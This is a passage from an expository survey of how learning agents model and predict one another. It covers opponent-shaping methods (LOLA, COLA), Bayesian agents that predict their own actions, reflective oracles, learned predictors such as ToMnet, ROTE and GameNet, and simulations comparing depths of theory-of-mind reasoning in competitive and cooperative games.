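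The equations give these results when the look-ahead rate is 0.1 and both players start from the same number. The LOLA row uses the exact anticipated loss instead of the linear approximation, and the last row shows the limit as the order increases.

| Learners | Final value of x + y | Loss for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| Consistent | 1.17 | 0.20 |

Consistency halves the damage but does not eliminate it. Willi and colleagues prove that, at any look-ahead rate, a consistent solution with linear updates can preserve at most one of the points where naive learners settle. The damage therefore does not come only from mispredicting the opponent, since each agent can predict the other's update correctly and still find it worthwhile to try to influence it.

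The tandem game also shows why adding orders can fail. At a look-ahead rate of 1, the update at order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y). If x + y = 1, a naive learner stays put, a LOLA agent raises its number by 4, and agents of the next two orders raise theirs by 12 and 28. The updates do not converge as the order increases, but COLA still finds a consistent pair of updates. There can be more than one such pair, although separate training runs found similar ones.

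COLA also did well in other small games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the unequal split and leave both with nothing. At a high look-ahead rate, only COLA reliably reached the equal split, while at a low rate every method tested reached the unequal one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods learned to defect at low rates, but at a high rate COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat with close to the best possible total payoff. These games had two players, and each agent had full access to the other's losses and parameters.

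An earlier fix, stable opponent shaping, mixes LOLA with look-ahead, a method that has strong convergence guarantees according to *LOQA* (2024). The mixture preserves the points where naive learners settle, but it is not consistent, because its agents still wrongly assume that their opponents are naive.

### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent using LOLA or COLA needs to know how the other agent learns. A Bayesian agent can instead start with many hypotheses about the other agent's policy, including policies that learn, and shift its belief towards those that predict well. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that this works in repeated games if each player best-responds to its beliefs and has a prior with a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The players' predictions then converge to the truth, and they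 end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium.

The prior probability of the true hypothesis, w, can be small. The agent's total expected prediction error over the whole game is at most −log w, so a prior of one in a thousand limits the total to about 10 bits, even if the game lasts forever. The other agent's policy can change during the game, because a hypothesis can describe how it changes.

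Priors that meet the condition for all the players at once are hard to find. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player assumes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. A player with this belief does best to keep playing one side until the opponent's past moves favour switching to the other. Neither player then follows a fixed probability, so each prior excludes the opponent's actual strategy.

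Each player could add the missing policy to its hypotheses. But a player with more hypotheses may have a different best response, which the opponent's enlarged set may not include. If the opponent adds that policy, its own best response may change too. Each round of additions adds roughly one level to a level-k hierarchy and leaves the top level unaccounted for. To end the loop, the players need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses of players who use that same set. John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, showed how hard this is to achieve with a large set.

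Considering every possible program does not solve the problem either. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers essentially all environments that a computer program can generate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Planning over all of them takes more computation than any of these programs can perform, so none of them can generate AIXI's own behaviour. An environment that contains a second AIXI agent is therefore not among those the first one considers.

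### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Computer scientists study uncomputable problems by imagining a program that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. An oracle for ordinary programs cannot answer every question about programs that use that oracle. Answering those questions requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limit for the programs that use it, so the oracles form another endless hierarchy.

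A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy because it answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Given a program and a threshold, it indicates whether the probability that the program outputs 1 is above the threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's randomness prevents paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. It would output 0 if the answer were yes and 1 if the answer were no, so either fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The equilibrium of matching pennies has the same structure, because both players can predict each other correctly only if each plays heads half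 the time.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to build a set of environments, some of which contain other agents that reason over the same set. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for agents that treat their own policy as separate from the environment. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can generally tell when it has settled.

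### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues extend this result to agents that model themselves as part of the world. Their embedded Bayesian agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which assigns a probability to every sequence of the agent's actions and percepts (its observations and rewards). Each hypothesis therefore describes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents together.

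The agent applies Bayes' rule after each of its own actions as well as after each percept, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the environment only after percepts. An embedded agent's own action is evidence about the environment, because a universe in which it cooperates may also be one in which similar agents cooperate.

Knowing about such similarities can make prediction easier. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies, and an agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other agent shares its policy. If the two policies are the same, its total error in predicting both is at most about 11 bits. If it treated the policies as unrelated, the bound would be about 20 bits. Meulemans and colleagues caution that a higher bound does not always mean more errors.

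They define a new equilibrium for such agents, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is a best response to its own predictions and those predictions match what actually happens. To evaluate an action, an agent predicts what will happen given that it takes that action. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong, which is why the equilibrium is called subjective. In the approximate version, the predictions only have to be within a distance ε of the truth.

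The main theorem applies to repeated games in which every agent sees all actions. It assumes that each agent's prior has a grain of truth about the universe, including the agent's own policy, and does not rule out any finite sequence of actions. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. To show that agents can meet the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues construct suitable priors in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that query the predictor itself.

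They call the result infinite-order theory of mind. The agent makes a single prediction based on universes that already contain agents predicting each other, and that prediction fits every level of "I think that you think" at once. The predictions are infinite-order in this sense, although no agent reasons through infinitely many levels.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if the two are certain to choose alike, each is in effect choosing between 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

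Meulemans and colleagues also analyse a version in which the agents do not know that they are copies. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the reward in the current round, so neither has a reason to build up goodwill as tit-for-tat does. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior as its own.

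Let c be the current probability that the other is a copy. If it is a copy, cooperating gains 1 compared with defecting, and if it is not, cooperating loses 1. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

and the agent cooperates once c is above one half. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would defect in each of the first k rounds if the other player did too. After k rounds of mutual defection,

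c = α / (α + (1 − α)·mₖ)

A copy was bound to make the same moves as the agent, while an independent player would have matched them only with probability mₖ. Each matching round therefore tends to make a copy more likely. For example, with α = 0.2 and some made-up values of mₖ:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability of a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | −0.60 |
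| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | 0.11 |

Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. If many policies in the prior always defected and kept mₖ from falling below 0.3, c would never rise above 45 percent and the same two agents would defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and the prior determines which one the agents reach. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, with a description only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

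### Whether the copy's choice is a reason to cooperate

The argument for cooperating depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. The agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, so causal decision theory recommends defecting to gain the extra payoff of 1.

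Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes its model describes, so treating its choice as an outside intervention would discard evidence and worsen its predictions. They add that evidential reasoning fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Functional decision theory, a third view, also favours cooperation, but it requires an agent to ask what would have happened if its deterministic algorithm had produced a different output. No one has yet given that question a precise mathematical meaning. An embedded agent avoids the question because it is uncertain which policy it is running.

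The reply makes a good case for using one's own actions as evidence when predicting others, but it is less convincing as an argument about choice. A causal decision theorist can accept that if an agent cooperates, its copy probably did too, and still hold that the agent would have earned 1 more by defecting.

An agent can also come to cooperate without regarding itself as part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that does so if it gives enough prior weight to an environment that copies its actions. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other agent's. In their most general setting, where agents may see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, such agents have mathematically the same subjective equilibria as agents that regard themselves as part of the world.

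In that setting, we can also infer very little about how well agents do from the fact that they are in a subjective equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can be part of one, given suitable beliefs. For instance, an agent may believe that departing from its usual policy would reveal that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It therefore never departs from the policy and never discovers its mistake. Deliberate exploration could correct such beliefs, but random exploration may be dangerous.

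### From ideal agents to practical ones

The ideal agents are uncomputable, and even with a manageable set of hypotheses, exact Bayesian updating usually takes too much computation. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they do not know how quickly the benefits would fade. They also analyse simpler agents that plan only a few steps ahead and use their self-prediction for everything after that. The proof that these agents eventually plan as well as the ideal ones relies on a further condition, which fails for the universal prior that favours short programs. This condition is unnecessary if the agents plan further and further ahead over time.

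The theory also assumes some of the agreement it is meant to explain. All the agents must consult the same oracle or inductor, whose answers are already consistent with one another. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and leave open how agents could achieve something similar without a shared oracle or inductor. Two robots from different manufacturers would have no common oracle and perhaps little similarity to exploit.

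For practical systems, Meulemans and colleagues point to large models that predict sequences of both actions and observations. Developers usually use the trained predictor as a starting point for a policy, which they then improve on past experience. Meulemans and colleagues suggest using the predictor itself to anticipate how other agents will change, and choosing actions on that basis. A model trained on records of agents that predict one another can produce a prediction directly, without simulating the regress of mutual prediction. They also suggest that agents built on the same underlying model could use their similarity to coordinate with little communication. Training a neural network to approximate Bayesian prediction well enough for this remains an open problem.

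They still see a use for a limited number of explicit reasoning steps. An imperfect predictor might predict better if it reasoned through a few levels of "I think that you think" before answering, because it could use the extra computation to approximate the ideal prediction. A perfect predictor would gain nothing from these steps, because they add no new observations.

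## Predicting others without assuming how they reason

An agent that can learn from data what others tend to do may not need a theory of how they reason. The methods described so far depend on assumptions about the other agent's depth of reasoning, its level-0 behaviour or its way of planning, or on a prior that contains the truth. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) argues that building models of other agents by hand becomes intractable as agents and tasks grow more complex. It proposes that an observer should instead watch many agents and learn what helps to predict them.

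Much everyday behaviour may also involve little reasoning. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a person stepping onto a pedestrian crossing. A driver can predict that the person will keep walking without knowing the person's destination or beliefs.

### Counting actions and fitting automata

The simplest subintentional models, such as fictitious play, count actions. If an agent has m possible actions and an observer has seen it act n times, n(a) of them with action a, the observer can estimate

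P(a) = (n(a) + α) / (n + m·α)

The constant α works like a count of imaginary earlier observations of each action. A small α suits agents that nearly always take the same action, and a large one suits agents whose actions vary. With five actions and α = 0.01, seeing an agent move left once raises the estimated probability of "left" from 20 to 96 percent. With α = 3, it rises only to 25 percent. According to Zhu and colleagues, Craig Boutilier studied this kind of opponent model in 1996, but only in tiny matrix games, in which each player chooses one row or column of a payoff table.

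Counting an opponent's past actions ignores what prompted each one. Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma alternates between cooperating and defecting against a tit-for-tat opponent. The opponent then cooperates half the time, so a player who only counts will predict each of its moves with 50 percent confidence. Modeling the opponent as an automaton with two internal states, "the player just cooperated" and "the player just defected", predicts every move correctly.

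An observer fits an automaton by looking for the states and transitions that best reproduce the recorded behaviour. Models with longer memories need much more data. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a model that keeps a separate count for every possible history of the last five rounds has 1,024 cases to learn.

### Learning from many agents at once

An observer with little data about one agent can draw on what it has learned about others. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network, the ToMnet, to do this by showing it a new agent in each training episode. Over many episodes, the network learned to learn about agents quickly, which is called meta-learning.

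ToMnet has three parts. The character network turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarize what the agent is generally like. The mental state network uses that summary and the current episode so far to summarize the agent's present state. The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the environment to predict the agent's next action, which object the agent will end up taking, and which squares it will visit.

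All the experiments took place on small grids with walls and coloured objects. In the first, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues created several "species", some with agents that nearly always made the same move and others with agents whose moves varied a lot. After the ToMnet was trained on 1,000 agents of one species, its predictions closely matched the counting formula above with the right α for that species, although it had not been given the formula.

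The agents in the second experiment planned perfectly, and each had its own favourite among four objects. The ToMnet learned to infer the favourite from a few observations of past behaviour. When a fifth of the agents were heavily penalised for moving and so usually took the nearest object, one past episode was often enough for this. If an agent had made a long detour to an object, the ToMnet predicted that it would do so again, but if it had taken the nearest object, the prediction was less confident.

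The next experiment used agents that were themselves trained neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones, inferring each agent's kind from its past episodes. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right.

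### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test for theory of mind by checking whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. In the Sally-Anne test, a child sees Sally put an object somewhere and leave, and then sees the object moved. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look where she put it.

In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object, walked away to reach a star, and then had to come back. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it missed any swap further away and headed for the old location. The ToMnet saw the whole grid, including the swap, and had to predict what an agent that had missed the swap would do.

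The ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would change the agent's next move and that distant ones would have much less effect. However, it wrongly predicted some reaction to swaps the agent could not see. The pattern was the same when the training episodes contained no swaps.

The test measures how much a swap changes the prediction, so a network could do well by learning only that agents react to things near them, without attributing beliefs to them. In a further experiment, the agents also reported where they thought each object was, and the ToMnet learned to predict these reports from behaviour. This is closer to attributing beliefs, but the training required access to the agents' beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that real-world observers have much less of this information.

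Later researchers have disagreed about how much theory of mind such networks learn. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) credits the ToMnet with showing that standard methods can learn something like a theory of mind, but cites evidence that standard networks have trouble representing false beliefs explicitly. It concludes that these networks probably need some built-in structure for representing rational action. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cautions that deep networks may solve theory-of-mind tasks by using shortcuts.

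*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reports more encouraging results. A network that had learned to answer questions about first-order beliefs almost perfectly also did better than chance on questions about more deeply nested beliefs. Across six settings, its average accuracy ranged from 56 to 79 percent for second-order beliefs and from 46 to 69 percent for third-order beliefs. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33 percent. A network can thus learn to handle nested beliefs to some extent without hand-built recursion, though its accuracy falls with depth.

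The original ToMnet observed only agents that were alone on their grids. Zhu and colleagues point out that it did not use what it learned about beliefs to plan among other agents. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams and predicts each teammate's next action. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) predicts a partner's intentions in the cooking game Overcooked, such as whether it is about to fetch an onion. The designers have to list the possible intentions in advance and train the network on correctly labeled examples, so the method still makes assumptions about the partner's goals, even though it makes none about the partner's depth of reasoning.

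### Behaviour as a program

A neural network usually needs many examples, and people cannot easily read what it has learned. Jha and colleagues' method, ROTE, instead describes an agent's behaviour as a short computer program. A language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did, then writes 30 Python programs that might have produced that behaviour. One program might make the agent patrol the walls clockwise, and another make it carry toys to chairs.

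ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. The prior for each program is the probability that the language model gave to its text, which tends to favour short programs. If a program predicts action a, ROTE treats it as giving a the probability 1 − ε and splits ε evenly among the other actions. With six actions and ε = 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each mistake multiplies it by 0.02. A program that gets all 20 observed actions right therefore ends up about 2,000 (45²) times as probable as one with the same prior that gets 18 right. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs and combines their answers according to their weights.

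Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a grid world, on people who acted out the same ten scripts, and on agents that a language model controlled as they did chores in a simulated house. The table compares ROTE with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals and then infers which ones fit. ROTE used the same language model throughout, while for the other two methods the table shows the best result from three models.

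| Method | Scripted agents, several steps | People, several steps | Household agents, next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 48% | 30% | 54% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE was the most accurate in every test. It predicted a person's next move about as accurately as the 25 people who tried the same task. But the comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence about whether modelling beliefs and goals helps. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the tests, and with two of the three language models it never made a correct prediction, which suggests that it was not working properly in these settings.

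A program can also be reused. After observing an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted its behaviour in a different grid without any new observations. It was less accurate there than in the original grid but still more accurate than the alternatives. Running a finished program takes very little time, so long predictions are much faster than with methods that query a language model at every step.

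ROTE works best for routines. It was better than people at predicting some repetitive tasks, such as walking up and down, but people were better at predicting goal-directed ones, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Requiring the programs to be strict automata made little difference to accuracy for scripted agents but clearly reduced it in the household. Jha and colleagues suggest that inferring goals and beliefs may suit such settings better.

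### Predicting human play in matrix games

Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) provided the strongest early evidence for predicting strategic behaviour directly. In *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, they combined data from nine experiments in which people played matrix games once, and trained a network to predict how often people chose each action.

Their network, later called GameNet, takes a table of both players' payoffs as input. It applies the same calculation to every cell, so the order of the actions makes no difference and the table can be any size. It can also compare each cell with the highest value in its row or column. Optional further layers add explicit strategic reasoning by computing a response to the other player's predicted behaviour, then a response to that response, and so on.

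The best version used no explicit reasoning and predicted play better than the leading model at the time, a cognitive hierarchy with noisy choice and hand-designed rules for level-0 players. Adding steps of reasoning improved the fit to the training data but worsened predictions on new data. The result seemed to show that predicting people well does not require a model of strategic reasoning.

D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, showed that this conclusion was too strong, because the basic layers of GameNet can perform strategic reasoning themselves. An example from Hartford's paper shows how. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

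| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 3, 5 | 18, 8 |
| Middle | 5, 3 | 20, 20 | 0, 25 |
| Bottom | 8, 18 | 25, 0 | 15, 15 |

A row player who considers only their own highest possible payoff chooses Bottom, hoping for 25. A row player who expects the column player to think that way predicts Right, where the column player could earn 25, and chooses Top for a payoff of 18. GameNet can reproduce the second player's choice by taking the column player's highest payoff in each column, finding the largest of these, and then comparing the row player's payoffs in that column. D'Eon and colleagues prove that three hidden layers are enough for this.

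They then built a network, ElementaryNet, that cannot reason in this way. It first reduces the two payoffs in each cell to one number, such as their sum, their difference or just one of them. A strategic player needs the other player's payoffs to predict a move and their own to choose a reply, but a single number does not preserve enough information for both.

The researchers tested both networks on 366 games from 12 studies, with about 26,500 observed choices. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a cognitive hierarchy with only two adjustable parameters and random level-0 players. With one explicit step of reasoning added, it did as well as GameNet. Explicit reasoning also improved GameNet, contrary to the 2016 result. People's choices in these games therefore reflect strategic reasoning, and GameNet had probably learned some of it from the data. ElementaryNet predicted worse with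 two or three steps than with one, possibly because the larger models overfitted.

The practical case for learned predictors still holds. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a network also predicted people better than the leading theories did in a much larger set of games.

### When incentives change or the other agent adapts

A predictor that has learned only from past behaviour may fail when the reasons for that behaviour change. Suppose a robot's partner has always fetched boxes from the left room because they were worth more. If boxes in the right room become more valuable, a predictor that models the partner as a planner predicts the switch immediately, while one that relies on the partner's past actions predicts another trip to the left. The risk depends partly on what information the predictor receives. GameNet receives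 the payoffs and can respond to new ones if they resemble those in its training data. The ToMnet is never given an agent's rewards, so it can detect a change only after the agent starts to behave differently.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar kind of change with animations based on infant studies. In one scenario, an agent jumps over a wall to reach an object, and then the wall disappears. An observer who understands why the agent jumped should be surprised if it jumps again. An extended ToMnet did reasonably well on scenes like those in its training data but poorly on new physical situations. A competing system with built-in models of planning and physics generalised better. The test suited that system, however, because the animated agents normally took efficient routes to their goals, as its planner assumed.

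An opponent that adapts to the prediction causes a different problem. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player counts the opponent's moves and plays whatever beats the most common one. After 100 rounds with 60 papers, 20 rocks and 20 scissors, the player chooses scissors. An opponent who understands this can switch to rock and win the next 40 rounds, until rock is as common as paper in the player's count. Buergi and colleagues' experiments suggest that people reason about each other in this game.

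A learned predictor could handle such opponents if its training data included agents that adapt. But the data would have to include opponents' responses to that particular predictor, which nobody can collect before it starts to play, except in simulation. The ToMnet experiments did not test this, because the agents had no reason to react to the observer or mislead it.

Defenders of direct prediction can reply that a wrong model of reasoning also fails. In Tian and colleagues' test, the method that assumed every driver used one step of reasoning often misjudged who would yield. Hartford and colleagues point to security games, where researchers improved defences against human attackers by dropping the assumption of perfect rationality.

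Training on more varied agents can also make a learned predictor more robust. A ToMnet trained on one species of random agents predicted other species less well, but one trained on a mix of nearly deterministic and highly variable agents learned to account for either kind. It still needed examples of each in training, so choosing the training agents is much like choosing a prior over types of reasoner.

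A model can also combine learning with some assumptions about reasoning. The version of ElementaryNet with one explicit step learns from data the level-0 behaviour that modellers usually have to stipulate, while the explicit step calculates a noisy best response from the payoffs. Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise expected that future versions of the ToMnet would need mild built-in assumptions about how agents behave.

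## Whether deeper reasoning improves results

Reasoning one step further than an opponent usually helps. This might be because depth is an advantage against anyone, or because depth helps only when it fits the other agent's. If depth always helps, designers should build agents that reason as deeply as their computers allow; otherwise, agents should find out how their partner reasons and adjust to it. The results so far are mixed. Higher levels of GR2 learned the stag hunt faster, but a second-order LOLA agent did worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent would. Simulations in which researchers set both players' depth can better separate the two explanations.

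### What each further order adds in competition

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had agents of orders 0 to 4 play four zero-sum games. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors: the ordinary game, an "elemental" version with five moves that each lose to exactly one other, and rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, with five moves that each lose to two others. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids a different one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average in all four games, so any profit has to come from predicting the opponent.

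A ToM-0 agent in this study keeps a probability b(a) for each of the opponent's possible moves. After every round, it multiplies all of these probabilities by 1 − η and adds η to the probability of the move it has just seen, where η is its learning speed, between 0 and 1. It then plays the best response to the updated probabilities. This makes it behave like a level-1 player in Buergi's model of the same game, so each ToM order here corresponds to a level one higher in that model.

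A ToM-1 agent also works out what a ToM-0 opponent would do after watching the agent's own moves. This gives a single predicted move, which the agent combines with its other beliefs according to its confidence c in first-order reasoning:

p(a) = (1 − c)·b(a) + c for the predicted move, and (1 − c)·b(a) for the others

Suppose that, based on the opponent's record, the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are 50, 30 and 20 percent. A ToM-0 agent would play paper. If first-order reasoning predicts paper with confidence c = 0.9, the probabilities become 5, 93 and 2 percent, and the agent plays scissors instead. Each further order of reasoning adds a prediction with its own confidence, and the agent mixes that prediction in using the same formula.

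The agent's confidence in each order starts at zero. It rises when that order's prediction comes true and falls when it doesn't, at the learning speed η. A higher order gains confidence only if no lower order made the same correct prediction, so the agent does not assume more depth than it needs to explain the opponent's moves. The scheme is similar to the Bayesian estimates of depth but simpler, and it lets a ToM-4 agent play at any order up to 4.

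In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, ToM-1 agents beat ToM-0 agents whenever their learning speed was above about 0.1, and won nearly every round if both sides learned quickly. ToM-2 agents beat ToM-1 agents by almost as much, but ToM-3 agents beat ToM-2 agents only narrowly and could lose to slow learners. ToM-4 agents had no advantage over ToM-3 agents, and whichever learned faster tended to win.

The gains shrank in the same way with five moves in the elemental version, and also in Limited Bidding, so having only three possible predictions in a three-move game does not seem to fully explain the pattern. De Weerd and colleagues attribute the small gain from third-order reasoning to the opponent's own adjustments. A ToM-3 agent and a ToM-2 agent both start at order 0. Each moves up to order 1 when its first-order predictions come true, and then to order 2 for the same reason. At that point all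 the ToM-2 agent's predictions fail, so it loses confidence and drops back to order 0. If the ToM-3 agent drops to order 1 to exploit this, the ToM-2 agent recognises the change and climbs again, so it never stays at one order for long.

Deeper reasoning also helped less when opponents were harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, every move has two equally good replies, and a ToM-2 agent that learned slowly lost to a ToM-1 agent. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, agents gained more from remembering the opponent's past moves than from modelling its beliefs. Theory of mind provided a benefit beyond memory only in more complex games such as Limited Bidding.

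Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found a steadier advantage for deeper reasoning. Their agents also had orders 0 to 4, and played hide-and-seek with two hiding places for 512 rounds. The deeper agent came out ahead in every pairing, but its lead shrank as the gap in depth grew, so a ToM-0 agent did worse against a ToM-1 agent than against a ToM-4 agent. A ToM-1 agent knows that it faces a ToM-0 agent and only has to learn how that agent updates its beliefs. A ToM-4 agent also has to work out which of four orders it faces, and its predictions are less precise.

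The results of the two studies differ on whether order 4 beats order 3. The length of play probably does not explain this, because de Weerd and colleagues got similar results with 100 games in a row. The agents also learned in different ways and had different numbers of moves to choose from. In both studies, the first step of reasoning about others improved results the most.

### Partners who do better at lower orders

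In a cooperative game, an agent benefits from being predictable to its partner. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated two agents, a sender and a receiver, that start in the centre of a 3×3 grid. Each has to finish on its own goal tile, but only the sender knows where the goals are. The sender moves first, and its route is the only message the receiver gets.

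The table gives the average number of times a pair failed before it had succeeded with all 56 combinations of goals. Some senders preferred the shortest route. Others preferred short routes that passed through the receiver's goal, as human senders tend to do.

| Sender's preference | Sender | ToM-0 receiver | ToM-1 receiver | ToM-2 receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | ToM-0 | 771 | 49 | 290 |
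| Shortest route | ToM-1 | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| Shortest route | ToM-2 | 258 | 52 | 144 |
| Through receiver's goal | ToM-0 | 776 | 7 | 109 |
| Through receiver's goal | ToM-1 | 225 | 85 | 13 |
| Through receiver's goal | ToM-2 | 249 | 0 | 0 |

Two ToM-0 agents failed almost 14 times per combination, far more often than if the receiver had guessed. They draw opposite conclusions from a mistake. If the receiver responds to a route by going to the wrong tile, the sender concludes that the route sends the receiver to that tile, while the receiver concludes that the route means some other tile. A ToM-1 receiver avoids the problem because it predicts what the sender will now expect.

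When senders preferred the shortest route, the best pair was a ToM-0 sender and a ToM-1 receiver. Having either agent reason more deeply increased the number of failures, so a ToM-1 sender paired with a ToM-1 receiver would do better without its theory of mind.

Second-order reasoning became useful once the receiver could learn from the sender's habits. For example, if the receiver's goal is the top right corner and the sender's is the top left, the sender could go right, up, left and left. A ToM-1 receiver would rule out the top middle tile, because the sender could have reached its own goal through that tile in two moves. But the route would also suit a goal at the middle right, so the receiver has to guess between two tiles. A ToM-2 sender foresees this and goes up, right, left and left, which makes sense only if the receiver's goal is the top right corner. Pairs with a ToM-2 sender and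 a ToM-1 or ToM-2 receiver never failed.

Most of the pairs that perform well in the table are one order apart, but the two ToM-2 agents perform well at equal depth. Each can reason at any order up to 2, and the sender and receiver have different roles, so equal depth does not make them act alike. Equal depth causes more problems in games where both partners have the same role.

### Which depths survive

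Devaine and colleagues had their agents play "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Two ToM-0 agents failed to coordinate, and so did two ToM-1 agents. Almost all other pairs coordinated, but reasoning beyond order 2 didn't improve results. ToM-1 agents scored highest of all when their partner reasoned more deeply, so being the less sophisticated partner didn't hurt their scores.

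Pairs of agents with the same theory of mind (ToM) order, 2 or above, succeeded because the two agents formed different mistaken beliefs about each other. Over many rounds, one of two ToM-2 agents came to believe that its partner was a ToM-0 agent, and the other that its partner was a ToM-1 agent. They then behaved like a ToM-1 and a ToM-2 agent and coordinated well. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, both agents in a pair of equal order usually concluded that the other was one order below them.

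To find out which depths would last in a population, Devaine and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution:

dxₖ/dt = xₖ · (fₖ − f̄)

Here xₖ is the share of order-k agents, fₖ is their average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff across all agents. A type's share grows when it earns more than f̄ and shrinks when it earns less.

When all the encounters were hide-and-seek, ToM-0 agents died out first, then ToM-1 agents, and so on until only ToM-4 agents remained, the highest order the researchers had allowed. When all the encounters were cooperative, the population settled into a mixture of ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents. ToM-1 agents could not take over completely because two of them fail to coordinate, and agents above order 2 had no extra benefit to keep them in the population.

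When agents had both kinds of encounter, the mixture of ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents appeared once the share of cooperative encounters passed a threshold, which was lower in longer games. ToM-0 agents survived only when games lasted a single round. Adding players who always followed the Nash equilibrium, or who learned only from rewards, made little difference. A limit on the depth of reasoning can therefore arise even if deeper reasoning doesn't require more energy or a larger brain.

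The result may also apply to people, who seem to reason only a few steps ahead. But one game represents all competition and another all cooperation, and the ceiling on reasoning depth depends on how often each game occurs. Deeper reasoning also doesn't make these agents more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, where they defect at every order of reasoning.

### Pairs that are one order apart

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* argues that the fit between two agents' theory-of-mind orders matters more than either agent's depth of reasoning. In its simplest test, two agents run by the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B choose between A and B for 15 rounds without communicating. Each earns 5 points whenever their choices differ, for a maximum of 75. The researchers start every game from a round in which both agents chose the same option, because agents that are already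 coordinated tend to stay coordinated.

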